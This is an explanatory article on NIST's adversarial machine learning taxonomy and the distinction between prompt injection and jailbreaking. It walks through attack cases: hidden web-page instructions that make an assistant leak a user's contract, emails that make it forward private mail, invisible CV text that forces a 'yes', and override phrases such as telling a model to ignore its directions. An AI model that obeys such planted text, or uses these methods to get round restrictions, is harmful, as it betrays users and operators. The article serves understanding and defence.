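# The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection

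## What the NIST report is and why the names of attacks matter

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes NIST AI 100-2, a reference work on attacks against artificial intelligence systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts the known attacks into classes, names and defines each class, and reviews the defences against it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and of ways to withstand them.

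Some writers on AI security have used the name "prompt injection" for two different attacks. In the first, a user carefully phrases a request to get a public chatbot to give advice that the company behind it has forbidden it to give. In the second, a stranger emails an office worker whose AI assistant handles her email. The message contains instructions meant for the assistant, which then forwards her private mail to the stranger. Other writers use "prompt injection" only for the second attack and call the first a "jailbreak". Practitioners still disagree about whether the distinction is worth making.

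When both attacks are called "prompt injection", the name doesn't show whether the user is the attacker, like the chatbot user who defeats the company's rule, or the victim, like the office worker who only opened her mail. A tester who reports that a product withstood "prompt injection" may have tried only one of these attacks, and a customer who reads the report cannot tell which. The NIST report aims to standardize such terms so that people who build, test and regulate AI systems use them to mean the same thing.

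### Models, prompts and agents

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the training stage, developers run many examples through an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model makes few errors by some chosen measure. In the deployment stage, they use the trained model on new inputs. NIST's news release for the 2024 edition gave the examples of a self-driving car trained on images of highways and road signs, and a chatbot trained on records of online conversations. An attacker can interfere at either stage, by slipping bad examples into the training data or by tampering with what the deployed model takes in, such as the markings on a stop sign.

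The NIST report divides AI systems into two classes. Predictive AI assigns a label or a value, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces content such as text or images. A language model is generative, and its developers train it in several steps. The 2025 edition includes a diagram of the steps used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of raw internet text. The developers then train it on a much smaller set of good answers written by people. Next, they collect human comparisons between answers and train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model.

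Developers use the later training steps to make a model safer as well as more helpful. Pre-training gives a model many abilities, some of them harmful or unwanted. In safety training, developers reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. This can teach it to turn such requests down, but it does not necessarily remove the underlying ability. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can target the safety training itself and try to bring the harmful ability back. A user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice is often doing this.

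A language model in use works from a running text called its context. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer, followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The 2025 edition gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt tells it to be helpful and concise. The user asks for a company's net income in one quarter and then for its operating cash flow. These figures may not have been in the model's training data, so the application searches a store of documents, picks out two that look relevant, and adds them to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the operator change the information the model draws on by changing the documents, without changing the model.

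An agent can also take actions. It is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt and checks the output. If the output calls for a tool, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email program, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and prompts the model again. The loop continues until the task is done.

Several parties contribute to what the model takes in: the company that trained it, the designer of the application, the user, and whoever wrote the documents, web pages and emails that the application fetches. The designer trusts these parties to very different degrees, but the model receives all their words through one channel that doesn't separate instructions from data. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a document as if it were a command.

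The email attack follows fairly directly from this. The office worker asks her assistant to summarise the morning's post. The software fetches her messages, including the stranger's, and places them all in the context. The model treats the stranger's instructions as part of its task and produces a request to forward certain emails, which the software then carries out. The stranger doesn't need an account with the assistant and only has to put text where the assistant will find it. Vassilev and colleagues include a similar case among the attacks that researchers have theorised or demonstrated.

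Getting the forbidden advice requires no tools or outside documents. The user types his own messages and tries to get past a restriction on the model's output. That restriction may come from safety training or from a line in the system prompt, and NIST's current definitions of jailbreak and prompt injection depend partly on which it is.

### NIST and the standing of the report

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, works on measurement science, standards and technology. The law firm Goodwin Procter, in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), describes it as a non-regulatory agency that promotes innovation through technical standards.

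The report is an informative reference for voluntary use. According to a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and in the draft before them, that is what words such as "guidance" mean in the document, which creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. The report also doesn't advise how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the application. It is intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Its lead author, NIST computer scientist Apostol Vassilev, said in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that organisations should use it alongside the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's broader guide to managing AI risks.

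Any influence the report has must therefore come through other documents. According to the report, its taxonomy and terminology are meant to inform other standards and future practice guides. If the writers of those texts borrow a definition, it can become binding through a contract or a procurement rule. Vassilev called the report "our standard" when speaking to SC Media, which is looser than the footnote allows but probably close to how many readers treat it.

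### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST released its first taxonomy as a draft, NISTIR 8269, on 30 October 2019 and invited comments until the end of January 2020 (NIST, 2019). The draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, arranged attacks, defences and consequences in a hierarchy and added a glossary. It was still a draft when NIST replaced it more than three years later.

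The replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), came out on 8 March 2023 as the first public draft of NIST AI 100-2. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University wrote it with Vassilev. They thanked the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, Germany's federal office for information security, two American universities and Google for comments on earlier text. They organised the field around three kinds of attack. Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, poisoning means interfering with a model during training, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its data. The introduction mentioned language models, but the draft had no separate part on generative AI and no heading on prompt injection or jailbreaking. NIST kept the draft open for comment until 30 September 2023 and asked readers,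 among other things, whether any new terminology needed standardising.

NIST approved the final text on 2 January 2024 and published it two days later. Its number, NIST AI 100-2e2023, keeps the year of the draft. Two researchers from the AI security company Robust Intelligence, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, had joined as authors since the draft. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, split the taxonomy into a predictive part and a generative part. They added a fourth kind of attack for generative systems, which they called abuse, and gave "direct prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" a section each. They made only modest claims for the defences. In NIST's news release, Vassilev said that the theoretical problems of securing AI algorithms remained unsolved and that anyone who said otherwise was selling snake oil.

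The second edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, followed on 24 March 2025. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, then a body within NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute joined the four earlier authors. The literature had grown quickly. The March 2023 draft reported more than 5,000 papers on the subject from 2021 and 2022, a figure the 2024 edition repeated. The 2025 edition reported more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024.

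They rewrote the generative half accordingly. They added a section on the security of agents, renamed "abuse" to "misuse" and changed the definitions of jailbreak and prompt injection. They also added an index that gives each type of attack an identifier, so that readers can check that they are discussing the same thing. NIST announced in a bulletin to its subscribers that it had "finalized" its guidelines, which is a little confusing because its document history already lists the January 2024 text as final.

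On 1 April 2025, NIST uploaded a corrected PDF that updated the authors' affiliations to reflect company takeovers and renamed institutions (Fordyce and Anderson are now listed under Cisco). It also improved the descriptions of the figures for readers who cannot see them. On 3 June, NIST posted a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins, and left the correction for a future revision.

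That revision has not appeared. When NIST released the 2025 edition, it said it planned to update the report every year, but in autumn 2026 the official page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues still mentioned no successor, final or draft. The OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in its register of AI policies that an OECD analyst updated in May 2026, also lists the March 2025 edition. NIST has continued to work on AI security in other documents. In December 2025, for instance, it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which is separate from the taxonomy and which Goodwin Procter describes as a guide to applying NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

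### A common vocabulary

Every version of the NIST report since March 2023 has given standard terminology as its first aim and has named two groups that need it, machine learning researchers and cybersecurity specialists. Both groups study attacks on AI, but they came to the subject using different terms. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues write that the differences between communities are notable and that it is important to work towards bridging them.

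Security specialists traditionally speak of breaches of "confidentiality", while researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to say "privacy", even for the theft of a model's parameters, which involves no one's private life. The NIST report keeps "privacy" and explains the discrepancy. Its glossary also notes that some people use "trojan", an old computer security term for malicious code inside an innocent-looking program, interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", the term for a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model.

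In choices like these, the NIST report mostly records what people in the field already say. It describes its definitions as "a starting point for understanding and aligning on key concepts", and the list is not intended to be exhaustive. This caution is justified, because even the 2025 edition is inconsistent. Its glossary defines direct prompt injection as only one part of the attacks that users can make through their own prompts, but its index uses the single entry "Prompt Injection" for all of them, including jailbreaks.

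## How the taxonomy classifies an attack

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge of the system. The 2024 edition has the same five dimensions with slightly different wording. The classification relies mainly on goals and capabilities. In the diagrams, each goal sits at the centre of a circle, the capabilities that can be used to achieve it form the outer ring, and the names of attacks branch off from the capabilities.

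The taxonomy does not cover inaccuracy or bad design when no attacker is involved. It also excludes break-ins to the computers on which an AI system runs, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

### System type and life-cycle stage

The division between predictive and generative AI isn't strict. Data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction (learning a model's inner details by querying it) apply to both, and people sometimes use a generative model for a predictive task such as deciding whether a review is favourable.

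The two main stages in the taxonomy are training, when poisoning attacks happen, and deployment, when evasion and privacy attacks happen. An attacker who poisons a model may control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm.

Generative AI complicates the training stage because different organisations often carry out different parts of it. One company pre-trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a particular use, and a third builds it into a product. An attacker can reach the third company's customers by publishing a corrupted model for others to build on. Researchers have found that some planted faults survive later fine-tuning and safety training. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and must then present it to the model after deployment.

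### The three shared goals

Three goals apply to both types of system. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues matched them to availability, integrity and confidentiality, the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect.

In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. For example, an energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume far more computation and energy than usual. The 2024 definition was about performance instead of access, so it clearly covered a poisoned spam filter that answered promptly but got nearly everything wrong. Such a filter probably still counts, because the 2025 glossary includes access to a system's "outputs or functionality", but this depends on treating a useless filter as one that has lost its functionality.

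In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that serve the attacker. A spammer does this by rewording a message until the filter lets it through. With generative AI, the attacker can exploit people's trust in an assistant, for instance by getting it to recommend a fraudulent product.

In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, which may concern the model's training data, parameters or architecture. With generative AI, this information also includes material the model can access while running, such as a company's internal documents.

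### Privacy attacks

The NIST report uses "privacy" as machine learning researchers do, to cover both the exposure of personal records and the theft of a company's model. It reserves "data confidentiality" for the protection of sensitive information from unauthorised access. Developers can protect data and parameters during training with cryptographic methods, but the finished model can still leak information to anyone who queries it.

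Membership inference is an attack on the people in the data. The attacker wants to know whether one particular record was in the training set. If the model's developers trained it on patients with a rare disease, a "yes" reveals a diagnosis. One of the most widely used methods, from Yeom and colleagues, relies on the fact that training reduces a model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, on the examples it has seen. The attacker measures the loss on the target record *x* and applies a simple rule:

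guess that *x* was in the training set if loss(*x*) < *τ*

Here *τ* is a fixed threshold, which Yeom and colleagues set at the average loss on the training examples. The rule is crude because an easy record can have a low loss even if it was not in the training data. Sablayrolles and colleagues refined the rule by adjusting the threshold for each record.

In model extraction, the attacker queries a model that a company hosts and tries to work out its architecture or parameters from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that Jagielski and colleagues showed that an exact copy is impossible, so attackers settle for a different model that does the task about as well. However, Carlini and colleagues recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models whose makers had kept these details secret.

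A defense against one kind of privacy attack may not work against another. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from an algorithm's output. It therefore limits membership inference by definition, but it offers no guarantee against model extraction because it protects only the training data. A supplier who claims that a product resists "privacy attacks" has to specify which ones.

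The taxonomy also includes data reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers the contents of records, and property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the data as a whole, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute. For generative AI, it adds prompt extraction, the theft of a system prompt, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Using a small set of fixed queries, researchers recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain models and datasets.

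### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal, which changed between the editions. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues called it abuse and said it occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples were kinds of harmful content: hate speech, media that incites violence, and text, images or code for a cyberattack. Robust Intelligence, where two of the authors worked, described abuse in much the same way in its own summary.

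This definition was too broad to separate abuse from the other goals, since almost anyone who attacks a generative system is using it for their own purposes. The 2024 edition lists attacks that make a model give false summaries of documents, emails or search queries under integrity violations and again, in nearly the same words, under abuse. It also lists under abuse a case where researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize, which could equally be an integrity violation.

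In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced the attacker goal of abuse with misuse enablement. An attacker with this goal deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on using the system. Harm to others is now only an example of what such restrictions might prevent. Fraudulent recommendations, links to malware and false summaries that an attacker causes through a web page now come under integrity. Vassilev and colleagues justify the change by pointing out that attackers often use the same techniques whatever the forbidden content is, so a taxonomy can cover those techniques without listing the content.

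Under the changed definition, an attack counts as misuse enablement only if it gets round a technical restriction set by the system's owner. Suppose a furniture shop restricts its chatbot to discussing furniture, and a customer tricks it into writing a love poem. This is misuse enablement, even though the poem harms no one. A fraudster who uses his own unrestricted model to write scam letters does real harm and would fit the spirit of the 2024 examples, but he falls outside the definition because he has no restriction to get round. A user who breaks only a written policy, with no technical restriction in place, also falls outside it.

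It isn't always obvious who the owner is. The company that trained a model may have taught it to refuse certain requests, while the designer of an application may have added different rules in the system prompt. Both kinds of restriction count, but the definition doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing requests is changing their own copy, but Vassilev and colleagues still count this as an attack, which they call fine-tuning circumvention. The original developer's rules therefore seem to matter even after it has given the model away.

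The new definition is probably better for testers, because they can check whether a restriction held without first agreeing on what is harmful. It does not help them judge whether the restriction was sensible or whether the owner should have imposed others.

### What the attacker can do

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive AI, which are the same in both editions. They list four for generative AI, one of which changed in 2025.

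| Capability | What it means | Predictive AI, both editions | Generative AI, 2024 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or change training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the learning algorithm's code or the software libraries it uses | Yes | Yes | No |
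| Query access | The attacker can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | The attacker can alter the inputs that a deployed model receives | Yes | No | No |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples | Yes | No | No |
| Resource control | The attacker can alter documents, web pages or other material that the model will read | No | Yes | Yes |

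Unlike the other items on the list, label limit describes a power the attacker lacks. It distinguishes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples but someone else labels them. This is often more realistic than assuming the attacker also controls the labels.

Testing data control doesn't appear in either generative list. In practice, query access covers the prompts a user gives a deployed generative model, and resource control covers a stranger's text on a web page the model reads. The classification therefore records how hostile text reached the model, which usually also shows whether the user or an outsider wrote it. Query access can vary in strength. Some services let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind each word, which gives an attacker more control or information.

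For generative models, the taxonomy replaces source code control with model control, which reflects how people obtain these models. Many developers now let customers fine-tune a model through a public service, or release its parameters for anyone to download. In either case, an attacker can change the model without controlling the code that trained it.

The older entry covered a different danger, which came from the files used to store models. Several common formats allow a file to run any program on the computer that opens it, so an attacker can upload what looks like a useful model and take over the machines of people who download it. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues gave this flaw its own section and recommended a safer format. They left the section out of the 2025 edition, where they say that such supply-chain risks are critical, but that only attacks on the statistical, data-based properties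 of AI belong to adversarial machine learning.

That reasoning is sound, because a file of this kind would do the same damage if it contained no model. However, it leaves a gap for anyone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist. The 2025 edition still mentions scanning model files for vulnerabilities, but a security team would need another source to learn how dangerous the files can be.

### What the attacker knows

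An attacker's knowledge is a separate matter from his capabilities. Someone may be able to read a model's parameters without being able to change them, and reading them is often enough to design a much stronger attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers are in this position. Researchers assume it in order to test a system against the worst case, which includes an attacker who knows the defences and designs the attack around them.
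- In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's insides and uses the same interface as any customer. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical.
- Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training data.

An attacker can move from one level of knowledge to another. Model extraction is often a step towards a different attack, because an attacker who recovers part of a model through black-box queries can use it to plan a gray-box or white-box attack.

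### The NISTAML identifiers

All codes in the 2025 edition's index begin with "NISTAML". Two-digit codes mark the main headings: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply-chain attacks. Three-digit codes mark particular attacks, such as .022 for evasion and .033 for membership inference. In slides presenting the edition, Vassilev said the index would allow precise references to attacks and defences. He also expected it to help companies build products that check compliance, and to prepare for a future software interface to the taxonomy. In its announcement, NIST (2025) gave the more modest purpose of helping readers understand, navigate and cite the report.

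The same attack often appears under several headings because an attacker can use one technique for different ends. Indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. It has the code .015 under all three because the technique is the same. For example, an attacker could plant text on a web page that sends an assistant into an endless task, makes it recommend a fake shop, or makes it reveal a user's data.

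For many attacks, the first two digits of the code show the main heading. But .015 begins with the digits for availability, and two of its three uses have nothing to do with availability. Model poisoning instead has separate codes for availability (.011), integrity (.026) and the supply chain (.051). The supply-chain heading describes the route by which an attacker reaches the system rather than a goal. Some codes in the body of the report, such as .017 for time-consuming background tasks, do not appear in the index.

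These are small faults in a first attempt, but they matter for the compliance products that Vassilev had in mind. A certificate that listed only the code .015 would not show whether the tester had tried to slow the assistant down or use it to steal data, so the tester would also need to give the code for the goal.

### A worked example

Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract to an AI assistant and then asks it to summarise a web article in which a stranger has hidden instructions. The assistant fetches the page, and the model treats the hidden text as part of its task. The model writes a request to a web address that the stranger controls, with passages from the contract attached to the address. The assistant's software sends the request, and the stranger reads the passages in his server's logs. PromptArmor and Greshake documented a real case of this kind in 2023, involving the writing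 service Writer.com, and Vassilev and colleagues cite it.

The system is generative, and the attack takes place at deployment, because the stranger has not interfered with training. His main goal is a privacy compromise. His capability is resource control, because he can edit a page that the model will read but never sends it a prompt. Black-box knowledge is probably enough, since he only has to guess that the assistant reads web pages and can open addresses. A more ambitious attacker could use white-box access to a similar model to find wording that works more reliably.

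The index lists the technique as indirect prompt injection (.015) and the result as "compromising connected resources" (.039), both under privacy (.03). Someone could reasonably add integrity (.02), because the assistant stopped doing the user's task properly and did the stranger's. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which the model gathers information about the user and then leaks it, as a blend of integrity and privacy. Misuse enablement might also apply if the owner had installed a filter to stop files from leaving and the stranger deliberately bypassed it. The goals can overlap, and there is no rule for choosing the main one.

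Small changes to the case can change its classification. If the hidden text only made the assistant praise a worthless product, the goal would change to integrity, but the capability would stay the same. If the user himself typed a request that made the assistant reveal another customer's contract, the goal would still be privacy, but the capability would be query access.

### Names tied to goals and names tied to capabilities

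The taxonomy's most useful feature is that it separates an attacker's goals from their capabilities. A company that wants to protect its users' files can look under privacy and find attacks through training data, prompts and outside documents grouped together. An engineer who has connected an assistant to the web can start from resource control and see what an attacker might achieve with a hostile page.

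Attack names do not follow the same division, because some depend on what the attacker can do and others on what he wants. Data poisoning means he controls part of the training data, whatever his goal, and indirect prompt injection means he works through material the model reads. Membership inference and prompt extraction are defined by the information he wants. In the 2025 glossary, "jailbreak" depends on both capability and intent, since the attacker must be the system's main user and must intend to get around restrictions on its outputs.

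One attack can have two correct names. If an attacker plants text on a web page that makes an assistant reveal its system prompt, one analyst may record it as indirect prompt injection and another as prompt extraction. Their counts of each type of attack will then differ. They could avoid this by recording the attacker's goal and capability separately.

None of the five dimensions records who is harmed. When a stranger uses resource control, as in the contract example, the victim is often the user. But a stranger with the same goal and capability could use the same method to steal the application designer's system prompt, and the user might lose nothing.

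## Prompt injection

The first publications on prompt injection described a user who types hostile text into someone else's application. Publications a few months later described a third party who plants instructions in an email or a web page. Both attacks exploit the way an application combines its own instructions with text from a less trusted source and gives the model the result.

### The origin of the name

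In September 2022, data scientist Riley Goodside posted several examples on Twitter of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, failing at a simple translation task. He asked the model to translate English text into French, but the text was itself an instruction to ignore the directions and print a silly boast. GPT-3 printed the boast. Goodside then warned the model that the text might contain tricks and told it to translate anyway, but it printed the boast again.

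The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He argued that Goodside had found a security exploit, because developers were already building products on GPT-3 by joining strings of text together. He also got GPT-3 to reveal the wording of a translation prompt, and noted that a startup's prompt might be the most valuable part of its product. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. People soon got it to repeat its initial instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

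Goodside may not have been the first to find the attack. The AI security company Preamble says it reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company sent more examples the next day and kept the matter private until 22 September. Jose Selvi accepted this account in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, and credited Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the attack public.

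The evidence for the May date comes mainly from Preamble itself, but a dated paper supports the wider claim. Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues submitted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* on 5 September 2022, a week before Willison's post. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble. The team added a line to a classification prompt that told the model to disregard its instructions and give a wrong label, and they called this an "injection". They also mentioned a report to OpenAI.

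Branch and colleagues also tested older models, and recorded success rates of 42.5 per cent for BERT and 67.5 per cent for two of its relatives. Those figures are weak evidence of prompt injection, because BERT fills in missing words and was never built to follow instructions. It may have picked up the wrong label from the nearby text. The GPT-3 result is closer to what Goodside showed. Preamble therefore has a good claim to the earlier discovery, though Willison coined the full name. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* refers to what people "now" call prompt injection.

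### How instructions and data get mixed

A translation application shows the mechanism without any harm to anyone:

1. The designer writes a fixed instruction, such as "Translate the following text from English to Spanish."
2. A user types some text. In Willison's example, it was a sentence about a dog that protects the living room from chickens.
3. The application adds the user's text to the end of the instruction, which makes one string.
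4. Software converts the string into a single sequence of tokens.
5. The model calculates a likely next token from everything in the sequence, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the translation is complete.

Nothing in the sequence marks which tokens are the designer's instructions, so the model has to infer from the text what it should do. This usually works because ordinary text, such as a sentence about a dog, doesn't look like an instruction.

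Suppose a user asks a model to translate into Spanish an office notice that reads "Please answer in capital letters." The correct output is the same request in Spanish. But the prompt contains two requests, and the model might well follow the second one and write in capitals. This can happen without an attacker. Willison's list of his posts in *Prompt injection* includes one on "accidental prompt injection", which began when another developer's application read the documentation for Willison's software. An attacker writes the second request deliberately and words it so that the model is likely to follow it instead of the first.

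Designers can put markers around the user's text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. Developers can also train a model to give the designer's instructions priority, as they do with current chat models. These measures help, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the user's text. The model's tendency to treat the marked text as data comes from training, and the right text can sometimes overcome it.

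Separating instructions from input in the programming interface does not solve the problem either. In 2022, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-3 that took the instruction and the input separately, but Willison noted that text in the input could still override the instruction.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) later defined prompt injection as the vulnerability that exists when a developer joins a carefully written prompt end to end with untrusted input. By this definition, there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text, however bad the model's output may be. A person can therefore commit prompt injection by typing words into the translation application, but not by sending only those words to a bare model. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking.

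This criterion concerns how an application is built, so the translation tool is vulnerable even if nobody attacks it. NIST's 2025 definition instead makes prompt injection a kind of attack. In a security report, "we found prompt injection" could therefore mean either that a tester found a weak design or that an intruder had already exploited it.

Which text counts as trusted also depends on the application. The designer of a translation tool has no reason to trust the text a user submits. When the same user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the user's request is trusted and the page is not.

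### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

The first systematic study of these attacks, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), concentrated on hostile users and divided prompt injection by the attacker's goal. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a phrase of his choice instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, he makes it reveal the application's instructions. In NIST's scheme, goal hijacking would normally be an integrity violation, and prompt leaking is the privacy attack called prompt extraction.

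Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. They built attacks from interchangeable parts, including the instruction to the model, a row of separating characters and the phrase they wanted it to print, then changed one part at a time. Their best-known result is a 58.6 per cent success rate for goal hijacking against the strongest version of GPT-3 they tried, compared with 13.8 per cent against the weakest. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's, although the success rate did not rise steadily across the intermediate models.

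Small changes in the wording had large effects. The model printed its instructions only 2.9 per cent of the time when asked outright, but 23.6 per cent of the time when the request was presented as a spell-checking job. It printed a harmless phrase in 70 per cent of attempts, more often than it printed a hateful one. A tester who tried only hateful phrases would have underestimated how easily a user could take control of the model.

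OpenAI has long since replaced these models, so the percentages are of historical interest. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) still use the two categories. But the categories suit an application that only produces text, because an attacker may care very little about what the model prints if it can also send email or run programs.

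### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. It introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks like the one on the office worker, in which someone other than the user plants the hostile text.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. They found that instructions on the page could steer the model even if the user could not see them. They compared this to letting a stranger run a program on one's computer, because the retrieved text could change what the application did and which other services it called.

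Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the hostile text. An attacker can leave it on a web page or in a public code repository, or send it in an email. A short hidden instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The possible harms include data theft, fraud and malware, as in ordinary computer crime. An email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread the text to other people's assistants, as a computer worm spreads between machines. Some of these were scenarios rather than attacks the researchers had seen criminals carry out.

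The direct and indirect forms differ in who attacks and, usually, in who suffers:

| Case | Form | Who attacks | Whose instructions the attacker displaces | Who is mainly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a translation application to reveal its prompt | Direct | The user | The application designer's | The designer |
| Twitter users get a recruitment bot to post a threat | Direct | The people who tweet at the bot | The startup's | The startup |
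| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's assistant will score | Indirect | The applicant | The recruiter's | The recruiter and the other applicants |
| A stranger's email gets an assistant to forward private mail | Indirect | The stranger | The office worker's | The office worker |

The pattern of harm has exceptions, since a user who attacks a company's chatbot directly may obtain another customer's records, harming that customer too. The distinction is therefore better based on who attacks than on who is harmed.

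*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* instead classifies injections by the channel through which the text arrives. An injection is direct if it comes through user input and indirect if it comes from another external source. The two methods normally give the same result, but Greshake and colleagues mention a case where they differ. A user copies text from a website, unaware that the site's owner has inserted an instruction into it, and pastes it into a chatbot. This is a direct attack when classified by channel, because the text arrives as user input, but the attacker is the site's owner and the user is the victim. Greshake and colleagues include the case among their methods of indirect injection, which seems right, although the chatbot's records would show only that the user had entered the text.

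### A formal definition

Willison's description is enough to recognise a vulnerable application, but researchers comparing attacks also need to decide when one has succeeded. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) provides a definition for this purpose.

They treat a task as an instruction together with some data. The target task is the job that the user wants done. It has an instruction *sᵗ* and data *xᵗ*. If *f* is the language model and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text, the application normally returns:

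*f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ *xᵗ*)

The attacker wants a different job done, which Liu and colleagues call the injected task. It has its own instruction *sᵉ* and data *xᵉ*. The attacker uses some method *A* to combine these with the original data:

*x̃* = *A*(*xᵗ*, *sᵉ*, *xᵉ*)

The application then sends the altered data to the model in place of the original, so the user receives *f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ *x̃*). By their definition, a prompt injection attack modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task "instead of the target task".

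Their main example is screening job applicants. A hiring manager asks whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and wants a yes or no. This question is *sᵗ*, and the text of the CV is *xᵗ*. The applicant wants the answer to be "yes" whether or not it is true. The injected instruction *sᵉ* is to print something, and the injected data *xᵉ* is the word "yes". The applicant can add both to the CV in white letters on a white background. A person won't see them, but a program that extracts the text will include them.

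The function *A* represents how the attacker combines the pieces. In the simplest version, he adds the new instruction to the end of the data. He can also insert characters that suggest a change of subject, tell the model to disregard what came before, or add a false answer to the first task so that it appears finished. Liu and colleagues combined these methods into a new attack, which outperformed the existing ones in tests with ten language models and seven tasks. None of the ten defences they tested was sufficient. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) later found that existing defences were less successful than earlier studies had reported.

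In effect, the definition formalizes Willison's criterion: the application joins a trusted instruction *sᵗ* with untrusted data *x̃*. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change *sᵗ* or tamper with the model. This assumption rules out poisoning, as well as the case of a user who types a forbidden request into a bare chatbot, because that user supplies the instruction. The definition doesn't depend on who placed the hostile text in the data, so it can cover both direct and indirect prompt injection.

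Taken literally, the words "instead of" in the definition exclude attacks in which the assistant completes both the user's task and the attacker's. For example, an assistant might summarise a web article as requested and also send the user's confidential contract to a stranger. Few people would want the definition to exclude this attack. A careful attacker may prefer that the assistant finish the user's task, so that the user notices nothing.

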